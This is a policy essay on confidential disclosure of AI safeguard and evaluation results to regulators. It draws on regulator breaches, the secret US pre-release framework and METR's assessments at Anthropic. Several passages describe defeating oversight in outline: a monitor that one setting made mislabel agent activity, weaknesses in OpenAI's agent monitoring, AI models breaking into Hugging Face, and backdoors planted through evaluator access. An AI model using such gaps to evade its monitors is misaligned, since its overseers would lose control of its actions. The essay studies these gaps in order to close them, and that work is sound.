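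SecureBio's test of GPT-6.2 Astra supports their argument but also shows that two results can be too few. The version without safeguards refused none of the requests, and the versions with full production safeguards refused all of them. A regulator who saw only those results would have concluded that the safeguards worked perfectly. A weakness appeared only when SecureBio switched off the classifiers and left the model's own refusals in place. A jailbreak might defeat the classifiers, and OpenAI may switch them off for trusted users, so it matters whether any protection remains without them. For a model with several layers of protection, a regulator should ask for results with each important layer removed.

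### Private questions, marker strings and summaries

Keeping questions private is the best protection against contamination, provided they are new. Turner (2026) reports in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* that OpenAI collected 21 unpublished experimental results from seven academics for a test called Bio-Probe. Models had to predict which hypotheses the experiments would support, and none could have read the answers. But the test is small, and models could be trained on the answers once the academics publish them.

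Test makers can also publish some questions and withhold the rest. Outsiders can then check the public questions for faults, and a model that scores much higher on them than on comparable hidden ones has probably seen them before. SWE-bench Pro has 1,865 tasks from public, held-out and commercial code, according to Tessl, a software company. In February, OpenAI found much less contamination in SWE-bench Pro than in SWE-bench Verified, and no model could reproduce a complete fix from memory.

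If an evaluator sends private test questions to a model that runs on the developer's computers, the developer may still have them in its logs. The evaluator then needs either a firm agreement that nobody will train on those logs or a way to run the model elsewhere.

Test makers can mark questions that do circulate with a canary string, a unique run of characters placed in every file so that developers can find those files and remove them from training data. OpenAI recommends following these markers strictly and protecting published tests with passwords. A canary string fails if a developer ignores it or if somebody copies the questions without it. BIG-bench, a large collection of tests, pioneered the method in 2022, and at least two later models could reproduce its string, which suggests that some marked documents stayed in their training data. A developer could catch unmarked copies by searching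 its data for the questions, but only if it had them.

A developer can send a regulator its test questions and scoring method in confidence without contaminating training data, and a marker string would limit the damage if they leaked. The regulator can also keep its own questions secret from the developer. If a model refused 100% of the dangerous requests in the developer's test but only 60% of equally clear ones written by the regulator, the developer probably trained it too narrowly.

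Summaries work less well for a regulator than for the public, because the regulator is supposed to check the company's account. A summary of SecureBio's test that gave only the 2.1% refusal rate would have left out that the model sometimes substituted harmless sequences, which affects how serious the failure was. For ordinary tests, the regulator can read transcripts, such as the random samples the EU Code requires. For biological and cyber tests, it should at least get an independent evaluator's description of what the model did, and take full transcripts only if it can protect them.

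When details would be dangerous, Bowen and colleagues would let companies tell the public only whether a model crossed a set threshold. Government institutes would receive the full methods and results and write public summaries, though the American testing centre has reportedly halted its public reports. The proposal would also require companies to let government testers use the unprotected models, so that officials could run their own tests.

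Kolt and colleagues would also let competitors see the questions, but competitors are a much riskier audience. They train the models that the tests are supposed to measure, and a marker string protects a test only if they choose to respect it. Sending them the scores, a description of the method and some retired questions instead would let them learn from a test without spoiling the current version.

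## Whether governments can protect and properly use what they are told

Regulators don't train models, so sharing test questions with them is safer than sharing them with competitors. But a regulator can still fail to protect what companies tell it, use it for purposes other than safety, or let the secrecy that protects companies also hide its own decisions. AI regulators are too new to have much of a record of protecting information from theft, so the best evidence comes from regulators of chemical plants, medicines and banks.

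### Breaches at three regulators

The closest analogue to a report on a model's safeguards may be a chemical plant's security plan. Until July 2023, American plants that held dangerous chemicals had to tell the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) what they stored and how they guarded it, using an online system called the Chemical Security Assessment Tool. In January 2024, intruders got into this system through remote-access equipment made by Ivanti, four days after CISA had ordered federal agencies to protect themselves against flaws in Ivanti's products.

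Hackers breached the European Medicines Agency in late 2020, while it was assessing the first Covid-19 vaccines. From mid-2023 until early 2025, intruders could read officials' email at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises America's national banks. The OCC told Congress in April 2025 that this was a major incident.

| Regulator | What the intruders could reach | What regulated firms did next |
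|---|---|---|
| CISA | Lists of chemicals, assessments of weak points, site security plans, personal details of vetted staff | Had few reports left to withhold, because the law requiring them had lapsed |
| European Medicines Agency | Documents from the applications of Pfizer and BioNTech and of Moderna, and officials' emails | Went on with their applications, and the agency recommended both vaccines within a month |
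| OCC | About 150,000 emails, some with highly sensitive details of banks' finances | JPMorgan Chase and BNY cut back on sending the agency information electronically, Bloomberg reported |

These breaches may have done less damage than the table suggests. The chemical files were encrypted, and CISA found no evidence that anyone had copied them. Investigators have not publicly traced any later attack on a plant or a bank to the breaches, though it would be hard to know whether an attacker had read a stolen plan.

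The banks' reaction is the most worrying part for AI. A bank cannot keep its examiners out for long, even if it distrusts the security of their email, but a developer that shares information voluntarily, as developers do in Britain and the United States, can stop. One bad breach could therefore expose the files a regulator already holds and lead developers to stop sharing information with it.

In the vaccine and banking cases, the intruders reached officials' correspondence. Even if an AI developer uploads its report through a well-protected portal, two officials might later discuss the weakest part of a classifier by ordinary email. The length of the OCC breach also matters. A weakness that a company can fix in a day is little use to a thief a month later, but some of the jailbreaks that government testers found took months of work to address.

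The other two cases show less obvious problems. CISA still held the plants' security plans six months after the law that required them had lapsed, so the plants still faced the risk of those plans being stolen after the inspections had stopped. The thieves who took the vaccine emails altered some before posting them online, in a way that the European Medicines Agency said could undermine trust in vaccines. If someone published a doctored version of a developer's error rates, the developer might be able to refute it only by publishing the real ones.

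### How risk grows with the number of recipients

Each additional body that holds a developer's full report makes a leak more likely. If five bodies each had an independent 3% chance of a leak in any year, the chance that all five would keep the report safe for a year would be 0.97^5, or about 86%, so the chance of at least one leak would be about 14%. Over ten years, the chance of at least one leak would be about 26% with one body and 78% with five.

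The 3% figure is invented, and the calculation treats the five risks as independent. In practice, government bodies often use the same products, and one flaw can expose several at once, as the flaws in Ivanti's equipment did. That would make the chance of at least one leak in a year lower than 14%, but any leak would be more likely to involve several bodies. Some bodies are also less secure than others, and a thief can target the least secure one.

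What each body holds matters as much as how many bodies there are. Dividing reports among specialist agencies, as Kolt and colleagues suggested, would limit the damage from each leak. If five agencies each held a different fifth of the report, the chance of a leak somewhere would still be 14%, but a leak at one agency would expose only a fifth of the report. The expected loss would be the same as if one body held the whole report, and about a fifth of what it would be if all five agencies held full copies.

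This is a strong argument against sending working artefacts to competitors or outside experts, as well as to governments. It is a much weaker argument against sharing a classifier's overall error rates, since an attacker gains little from them, whoever leaks them.

### What the law asks of the people who hold the information

A legal duty of confidentiality can limit what information an agency collects, who reads it and how long the agency keeps it, though it does not stop a hacker. Three existing rules impose such limits to very different degrees.

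| Rule | What it covers | What holders must do |
|---|---|---|
| Article 78 of the EU AI Act | Information that authorities obtain under the Act, including trade secrets and source code | Request only what is strictly necessary, secure it, and delete it once they no longer need it |
| California's SB 53 | Incident reports and summaries of risk from internal use | Let only staff with a specific need to know see reports on internal use, and protect those reports from unauthorised access; both kinds are exempt from public-records requests |
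| American rules on nuclear "Safeguards Information" | Details of how nuclear plants protect themselves against sabotage and theft | Share it only with people who need it and have passed a background check, and keep it locked away |

Article 78 imposes a duty to delete old files. If CISA had been under a similar duty, it would have had to justify keeping the chemical plants' plans after the programme lapsed. But the article lets the AI Office decide which of its staff may read a document. It also lets the European Commission exchange confidential information with regulators in other countries, provided they have agreed to protect it.

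SB 53 limits which Cal OES staff may read reports on internal use, and it stops journalists and competitors from getting reports through public-records requests. But Cal OES can pass them to the governor, the legislature, the federal government or other state agencies. It must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, public safety, security and national defence. The law therefore does not cap the number of recipients, which matters given the calculation above.

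The nuclear rules are the strictest of the three and the best model for the most dangerous details of an AI safeguard. Safeguards Information is not classified, so a private company can create it and use it in daily work. Everyone who holds it must protect it, including the company and its contractors, and deliberate violations can be crimes. A similar rule for AI would also cover developers that receive reports, filling the gap in Kolt and colleagues' security requirements. The nuclear rules apply to only a narrow range of details about a plant, such as the layout of its alarms. A comparable category for AI could cover unrepaired jailbreaks, detection rules and the contents of a classifier, but not the classifier's measured performance.

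Even strict rules depend on staff to carry them out. CISA, the Treasury and the National Security Agency (NSA) now run the American government's classified tests of AI models. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, points out that the administration has cut CISA's staff by a third and forced out nearly all its senior career officials. The government still seems to take theft seriously. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 4 August reports that the unpublished White House framework would have companies store models in high-security environments during the government's review, limit employees' access and log who uses them. Those precautions would protect the models, but it is unclear what protects the documents that come with them.

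### Political and military uses of alignment information

A government could also keep a report secure but misuse it. Information about alignment is unusually open to misuse because it describes what a model will say about politics and which orders it will refuse. An official who wanted to change either would find it useful.

China's filing rules openly serve this purpose, because the tests providers must run include questions on politically forbidden subjects. The American rules are milder. In July 2025, President Trump signed an order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, that tells agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Developers must not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. A company can show compliance by disclosing its system prompt, specification or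 evaluations, which a safety regulator would also want.

This order has a reasonable defence. A government has to choose its software somehow, the rule applies only to what agencies buy, and few people want a civil servant's chatbot to campaign for a party. But someone must decide what counts as neutral, and the order singles out diversity, equity and inclusion as a destructive ideology. Developers also prefer to train one model for everybody, so a condition of sale to the government may affect the version the public uses. The order shows how alignment documents can become evidence in a political test, though not that officials have used them to make a developer change a model.

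Anthropic would not let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon wanted to use them for "any lawful purpose". The administration then designated the company a supply-chain risk, as Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* recounts. The government normally uses that label for suppliers that might expose it to sabotage or spying, but it applied the label to Anthropic over limits on what the company's models may do.

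In June 2026, the government imposed export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5, effectively taking them off the market. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the government then worked with Anthropic to strengthen the models' security before they became available again. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) adds that Amazon had taken concerns about safety at Anthropic to the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Amazon invests in Anthropic and also sells its own models.

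This episode has two plausible readings. Officials may have learned of a real weakness, stopped the release and insisted on a repair, as a safety regulator should. Or they may have been harder on a company they already disliked than they would have been on another. Outsiders cannot tell which is right, because the government had published no standard that the models failed to meet. A published standard would have protected both the company and the officials' reputation.

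None of these American cases depended on a confidential report about safeguards. The Pentagon learned of Anthropic's limits because the company stated them, and the Pentagon's leverage came from contracts and legal powers, so withholding technical details from a regulator would have given Anthropic little protection. Such details could still help officials apply pressure more precisely. For example, an official who had read the rubrics for military requests could ask for a change to one of them, and users might never notice.

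Publication protects against this kind of misuse better than secrecy does. If a developer publishes its specification, outsiders can see when a passage about surveillance is removed and test whether the model still follows the remaining passages. If the specification is unpublished, a government that has read it can ask for the same passage to be removed without the public finding out. This is a good reason to publish specifications even when the regulator already has them.

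A government that learns about a dangerous capability may also be tempted to use it. The NSA, which both protects American systems and breaks into foreign ones, reportedly kept a flaw in Windows secret for more than five years so that it could exploit it with a tool known as EternalBlue. A group called the Shadow Brokers obtained the tool and published it in April 2017. Microsoft had issued a repair a month earlier, but many organisations had not installed it, and in May the WannaCry attack used the flaw to disrupt computers around the world, including in British hospitals. If the NSA had reported the flaw to Microsoft immediately instead of exploiting it, it would not have had this tool for others to steal.

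The case matters because the NSA has a central role in the new American arrangements. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the agency's director sets the standard for which models need government review and decides which models meet it. The paper focuses mainly on the risk of error, since nobody outside the process has the expertise and access to catch mistakes. It proposes having federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, check the assessments. These centres already do classified work and don't rely on AI companies for money, but they do depend on the Defense Department, so they would be better at finding technical mistakes than at resisting a military use of what they found.

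### The framework that the White House won't publish

In the most recent American example, the government has kept its own rules secret. On 2 June 2026, Trump signed an order that called for a classified process to measure models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. It also called for a voluntary framework, due within 60 days, under which companies would give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. Selected customers, called "trusted partners", would also get early access.

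On 3 August, the White House said it had met the deadline but would not reveal what the framework contained. The next day, officials went through it with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 9 September that companies had since relied largely on memory because officials did not let anyone scan or photograph the document. Companies that officials had not invited learned even less about the framework.

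People at the meeting disclosed some of the framework's contents. It applies only to closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either. It also has no process for companies to report incidents publicly. Officials reportedly encouraged companies to share models that were nearly ready for release, not early versions. If so, the review would miss much of what happens inside a company, where the models that broke into Hugging Face were running.

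There are good reasons to keep parts of such a framework secret. Publishing a cyber test could spoil it, and a developer that knew the exact threshold could tune a model to score just below it. The executive order accordingly classified the tests. It neither required officials to publish the framework nor forbade them to. In *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), Axios expected the framework to cover confidentiality, intellectual property and insider risk. Publishing rules on these subjects would not obviously help an attacker.

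Secrecy can also discourage companies from joining a voluntary scheme. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* reports that companies that missed the briefing may not opt in because they don't know enough about what they would be joining. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which generally favours light regulation, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules to regulate the most important tech in the world". Objections therefore come from people who usually worry about too much regulation or too little security, as well as from those who want developers to publish everything.

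Other governments are in the same position as the companies left out. In *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, Conner (2026) asks whether the framework prevents American companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Anthropic and OpenAI were reportedly withholding models from Britain's AI Security Institute in September, and without the framework's text, its staff could not check whether the framework was the reason.

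### The lawsuit

Protect Democracy, a non-profit group that opposes what it sees as abuses of presidential power, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act in August and sued on 1 September. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) sets out the group's case. The group agrees that officials should test frontier models rigorously, but argues that the executive branch is choosing which products companies can release, and which customers get them first, without legislation or outside oversight. It also cites the government's treatment of Anthropic as a reason not to assume the government's good faith.

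The government responded quickly at first, but the 132 pages it produced were almost entirely redacted. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) includes pictures of the grey pages. Deana El-Mallawany, the group's lead lawyer, told Marcus that rules known only to a few powerful people were "fertile ground for corruption and autocratic abuse", and also for mistakes that openness might prevent.

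The two sides then reached an agreement about producing documents, but on 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the index that the government had to supply, which describes each record and the legal reason for withholding it.

| Records withheld | Pages | Main reasons given |
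|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated 31 July | 7 | National security; a law on sharing cybersecurity information; internal deliberation and legal advice |
| A draft of the executive order, dated 24 May | 7 | Internal deliberation and legal advice |
| 28 messages telling AI companies which trusted partners could have early access | 46 | National security; the same cybersecurity law; confidential business information |

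The claim about business information is probably the strongest of these. The government says it drew the names of trusted partners from customer lists that companies had submitted in confidence, and a competitor would like to see those lists. That would justify removing the names, but it seems a weaker reason to withhold the criteria for choosing the partners, if any exist. The Federation of American Scientists found no public criteria and wants the standards agency NIST to publish some.

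The government's reasons for withholding the framework are more troubling. The national security exemption applies only to information that officials have properly classified, but *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that only the framework's tests and thresholds were classified, not the framework itself. Either that report was wrong or the document's status changed. The government is also using a 2015 cybersecurity law, which encourages companies to share information about threats by keeping that information from the public, to withhold rules it wrote itself.

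A promise of secrecy meant to benefit companies can end up protecting the officials who receive their information. This is the risk that advocates of confidential reporting most need to take seriously. Legislators could reduce it by making clear that confidentiality covers what a developer submits, but not the criteria officials apply or the legal authority they rely on.

The index lists messages about trusted partners from 25 June to 17 September, so officials were already approving early access five weeks before they finished the framework. They were making decisions that mattered to companies before even a private text existed to guide them. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the government's reasons by early November, and a judge could still order some of the records released.

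### The halt to public reports

The United States used to publish more. Its testing centre, CAISI, evaluated models with the companies' cooperation and made some findings public. In June 2026, the Wall Street Journal, as relayed by Gizmodo, reported that officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, had told CAISI to pause its public reports while they put the new executive order into effect. The Journal said the instruction came amid fears that people could use advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. Cairncross's office later refused to release the framework.

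That fear could justify withholding particular findings. But Axios reported that officials also told the centre to take down an announcement that it had agreed to test more companies' models. The fear doesn't explain that decision, because those companies' names would not help anyone build a weapon.

Members of both parties objected that the centre had stopped publishing findings. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, supported the NSA's new role but thought that published findings help American researchers build better tests, and that the centre's public work on security flaws in DeepSeek's models had helped businesses avoid them (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, complained that the centre no longer published findings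 on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. The administration itself had told the centre to study these in its plan.

The halt was only partial, as the centre has continued to publish about methods and at least one foreign model. In July, the centre and Britain's AISI published a preliminary assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3, which found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. In November, the centre asked for public comments on draft guidance for measuring how much a model adds to what people can do, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). But Americans have lost most of what their government might have told them about American models, which are the ones most of them use.

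The centre has also become less independent. It has changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In April, its new director lost his job after four days, and Khanna wrote that many people blamed the administration's hostility to his former employer, Anthropic. His successor left within months. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked staff to report informally to one of its offices (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the*, 2026). Some critics fear that officials will tone down findings to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

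The American centre arguably came closer in 2024 than it does now to the independence and governance capacity that Kolt and colleagues wanted. A developer deciding what to disclose can't assume that the agency it trusts today will have the same leaders, or the same freedom to speak, two years after receiving the developer's report.

### When companies tell the government first

Information the US government received in December 2026 seems to have deserved its secrecy. On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had reported the weaknesses promptly to the government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the companies named no algorithm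 and will not publish their methods.

The weaknesses are in the mathematics, so nobody can fix them with a quick software patch. Organisations have to replace the affected cryptography, which may take years. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish switching their own systems in the first half of 2027.

Withholding the methods harms defenders unusually little in this case. NIST has already published standards for cryptography that should resist quantum computers, and the new weaknesses don't affect those standards. A bank can therefore start replacing its old systems without knowing how an attack works, while an attacker would gain a great deal from the method. Whether to name the algorithms is harder to decide, since doing so would help defenders choose which systems to replace first but would also help attackers work out where to look.

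The government acted on what it learned but communicated it less well. On 2 December, the NSA and two other federal bodies publicly urged organisations to move to the new standards faster. In their joint notice, they reported no immediate and widespread threat, but in its own notice the same day, the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). Readers without the details could not judge which was more accurate.

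The companies are also withholding exactly when they made the discoveries. That date would help attackers very little, but it would show outsiders how long officials knew before they warned anyone. That matters because the NSA could have used the weaknesses to read other countries' messages in the meantime, as it once used EternalBlue. There is no evidence that it did, and a short delay would be easy to defend, since officials had to confirm the findings and prepare their advice.

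## Whether a regulator can judge safeguards without keeping the details

A regulator might check a developer's safeguards at the company, or rely on someone else's check, and keep only the findings. It would then hold no detailed documents for thieves to steal or officials to misuse. The table shows the main ways of doing this.

| Method | What the inspector sees | What leaves the company | What can go wrong |
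|---|---|---|---|
| Testing the model over the internet | The model's answers, and sometimes its reasoning | Passwords or keys for access, and transcripts | The company chooses the version and how long testers have it |
| Reading documents on the premises | Reports, test records, code | What the reader remembers, and any notes the company allows | The documents may not match the systems in use |
| Working inside the company for months | Live systems, logs, staff | Findings, and whatever inspectors pick up by accident | Inspectors come to depend on the company's goodwill |
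| Publishing a reviewer's judgement | The full report, and other evidence the company offers | A verdict, minus redactions | Readers have to trust the reviewer |

### Testing from outside

Regulators can learn a good deal about a classifier without having a copy. They can send the same dangerous requests to the model with the safeguards on and with them off, and compare the answers. The American and British government testers used a similar method, though they also had design documents to guide them. Testers end up with transcripts, some of them dangerous, but the classifier and its training examples stay with the developer.

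Test results apply only to the version the company supplies. Before April 2026, a test of Anthropic's public service could have found that the biological classifiers worked well, even though they did not run on contractors' chats.

Outside testing can also be less thorough than it sounds. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had ten business days of access to the model over the internet, with its reasoning visible. But METR relied mainly on what Anthropic told it: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire, and an interview with one staff member. METR drafted the summary and approved the final text after Anthropic had a chance to edit it. METR was assessing the model's ability to do AI research, but a test of safeguards on these terms would have the same limits.

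A company can also refuse to take part in voluntary testing. Ruberry (2026) reports in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that Anthropic did so with Britain's AISI in September.

Remote testing creates its own security risk because the company has to give outsiders access. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) warns that attackers who took over an evaluator's access might steal a model's weights, remove its safety controls or insert a hidden backdoor. The warning draws on a framework for secure third-party access by Hurel and colleagues, which the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, published in 2026. The risk is greatest when testers can see the model's internal activity or retrain it, which is also when they can learn the most about its safeguards.

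Evaluators attract attackers. METR (2026) reports that in March 2026, somebody stole a key it used for public models and ran up a large bill. In May, attackers probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through an entry point it had exposed by mistake. METR believes they got nothing sensitive and treats both incidents as near misses.

### Reading on the company's premises

Other fields have long let outsiders read confidential material without taking it away. In American patent lawsuits, experts may read the other side's source code on secured computers at a lawyer's office, where someone logs every visit and nobody can remove a copy. Inspectors from the European Central Bank get a lockable room in the bank they are inspecting and read-only access to its systems. Illinois will let AI developers impose similar conditions on their auditors.

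An AI regulator could inspect a classifier in the same way. Its inspector would check that the training examples cover the subjects the developer listed, recalculate the two error rates from the test records, and take away only a note of whether the figures matched. A later breach of the regulator would expose the note but not the examples.

Keeping no copies would be more secure, but it would make later checks harder. If someone defeated the classifier six months after the visit, officials would have no file to consult, and a colleague who doubted the inspector's reading would have to go back to the company to repeat it. The company might have changed the files by then. To detect changes, the regulator could keep a digital fingerprint of each file, a short code calculated from its contents. The code would reveal almost nothing about a large file, but it would no longer match if anybody had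 altered the file. The company would also have to be required to keep the originals, as signatories of the EU Code must do with their safety documents.

Access to the material behind a report can help a regulator judge whether the argument supports the conclusion, even when the conclusion is right. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research and development. METR (2026) reviewed the argument with some non-public evidence and found that it did not adequately support the conclusion. Among other problems, Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, partly because of its own tests of the model.

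But reviewers can assess only what they see. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, covered a subject closer to safeguards. They worked only from Anthropic's internal report, so they could judge whether the argument was coherent but not whether the evidence was accurate. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any of it, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions. That is to Anthropic's credit, but the public may never hear about reviews that a company vetoes.

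### What METR found at Anthropic

METR had much deeper access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, which examined whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR put in the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks, held about 15 interviews, and studied internal data on test scores, training computation, staffing and the use of AI.

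METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times. Part of the evidence was that Anthropic's score on an index combining many benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

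Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it was protecting confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and say whether they mattered. It also listed the kinds of evidence it could not describe, including estimates of algorithmic progress.

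| METR's finding | What a public reader can check | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| The index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 | METR's reasoning, and the results of other assumptions, from 1.1 to 2.9 | Whether Anthropic's scores for unreleased models are right |
| AI caused about 80% of the acceleration | That METR considers this very uncertain | Some of the evidence METR used to compare explanations |
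| No obvious bottleneck would prevent further acceleration over the next year | Only that METR thinks so | Details of the bottlenecks and forecasts |

The scores for unreleased models matter a great deal because someone looking only at released models could argue that the pace had hardly changed, apart from one jump (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). METR could not have checked the internal scores by rerunning the tests. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, it worked from records and interviews, and neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models. METR also writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so a second reviewer might have read it differently, but none has seen it.

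METR's access did expose a difference between what Anthropic wrote publicly and privately. In its public August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, as Brinsa recounts, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. The company thought the true figure was more likely to be lower than higher, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private numbers that one of the company's main measures implied a speed-up of 1.97. It thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

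The wording mattered because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold that is met if the earlier pace doubles and AI is a plausible cause. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models Anthropic had in July posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but had not seen the unredacted text, reached a similar view of the threshold in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), using the public version of METR's assessment. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, citing what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress.

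Members of the public could not have found the difference in wording, because both versions of the sentence were defensible and only one was public. The discovery is good evidence that an independent reader can catch a misleading summary without publishing the document behind it.

### Who controls the evidence

METR kept control of its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could decline individual requests for data. Midway through, before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. A safety regulator would have been interested in that check, and could have insisted on it if the law gave inspectors that power.

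METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work. METR disclosed that one member of its team had received a job offer from Anthropic and declined it, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed the person's work. It also acknowledged that criticising a company's redactions could affect its future access to companies. An evaluator that depends on such access has a reason to be lenient, even if no company asks it to be.

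Anthropic broadly agrees with METR's conclusions, so the case is only weak evidence of what would happen if an evaluator found something the company strongly disputed. However, METR did publish its criticism of the August report, so Anthropic's right to redact did not prevent all unwelcome findings from being published.

Public officials have not been able to see the missing evidence either. In November, Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic for the unredacted report. White (2026), the company's head for the UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December, writing that the material was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers' work. She accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026) replied the same day that a reason not to publish something does not justify withholding it from a parliamentary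 committee that would receive it in confidence, and asked for a copy by 11 December.

Byrne is right that White's argument is about publication, but each extra copy makes a leak more likely, and a committee of politicians may not keep training secrets secure. The committee could instead send a technical adviser to read the report at Anthropic's offices and say whether METR's conclusions follow from it. That second opinion would answer much of the objection without creating another copy.

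METR's assessment is evidence about the speed of research, not about safeguards. A report on a classifier would contain fewer of the training secrets that Anthropic wanted to keep from competitors, so the company might redact less. Some evidence for this comes from METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. But details of monitoring would help a malicious employee or a misbehaving model, so companies would have a different reason to remove them.

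### Evaluators inside the company

The best evidence about inspecting safeguards comes from a smaller exercise in March 2026, in which one METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal AI agents. Charnock and colleagues report that METR found that changing one setting made the system mislabel an agent's activity, so that monitors were much less likely to check it. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone who did not know Anthropic's infrastructure. Someone reading a description of the monitoring would probably have missed it, and a tester with access only to the model could not have looked for it.

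An attacker could exploit that setting while it worked, but Anthropic could fix it and METR could then describe it publicly. Outsiders could learn that the monitoring had a gap without the logs and code leaving the company.

Two exercises at OpenAI went less smoothly. METR and Redwood Research spent six days on site investigating the Hugging Face break-in. They could not question the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data, and they had to rely on unreliable AI tools for much of the analysis. In a separate three-week exercise, the two groups found weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents. OpenAI says it has repaired those that affected its working systems. METR has not verified this, according to Bot Mutiny, and inspectors who leave after three weeks can't confirm later repairs.

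Charnock and colleagues propose "embedded assessments", in which evaluators get the same kind of access as an employee to a developer's systems, staff and documents, usually in its offices. The assessments would begin with three subjects.

| Subject | What evaluators would check |
|---|---|
| Monitoring of internal agents | Whether monitors cover the activity that matters and flag harmful behaviour, and whether anyone acts on the flags |
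| Security controls and permissions | What restrictions the developer puts on its agents, and whether they can get around them |
| Model alignment | Whether models deceive or cheat at any stage of their development, and whether present training methods will work on more capable ones |

The paper calls for continuous assessment because a developer constantly changes its models and their permissions. Evaluators would have the same access as staff doing similar work, and the developer would have to give a reason for refusing any further access. The evaluators would publish a detailed report at least every three months. The developer could redact sensitive information, but not findings that are only embarrassing. The evaluators would state whether a redaction affected their conclusions.

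These terms would have improved on METR's in some ways, since Anthropic would have had to explain why it dropped the check on computing power, but they might not have changed the redactions much. Information that helps rivals is sensitive by any reasonable definition, so a company could follow the proposed rule and still remove most of the best evidence.

Developers have already moved towards this arrangement. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised evaluators employee-like access after the summer's incidents. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious people or is commercially sensitive, so evaluators will see it and share evidence and conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six METR employees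 work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, and that Anthropic can still require some redactions. Because they use Anthropic's equipment, a break-in at METR should do Anthropic less damage.

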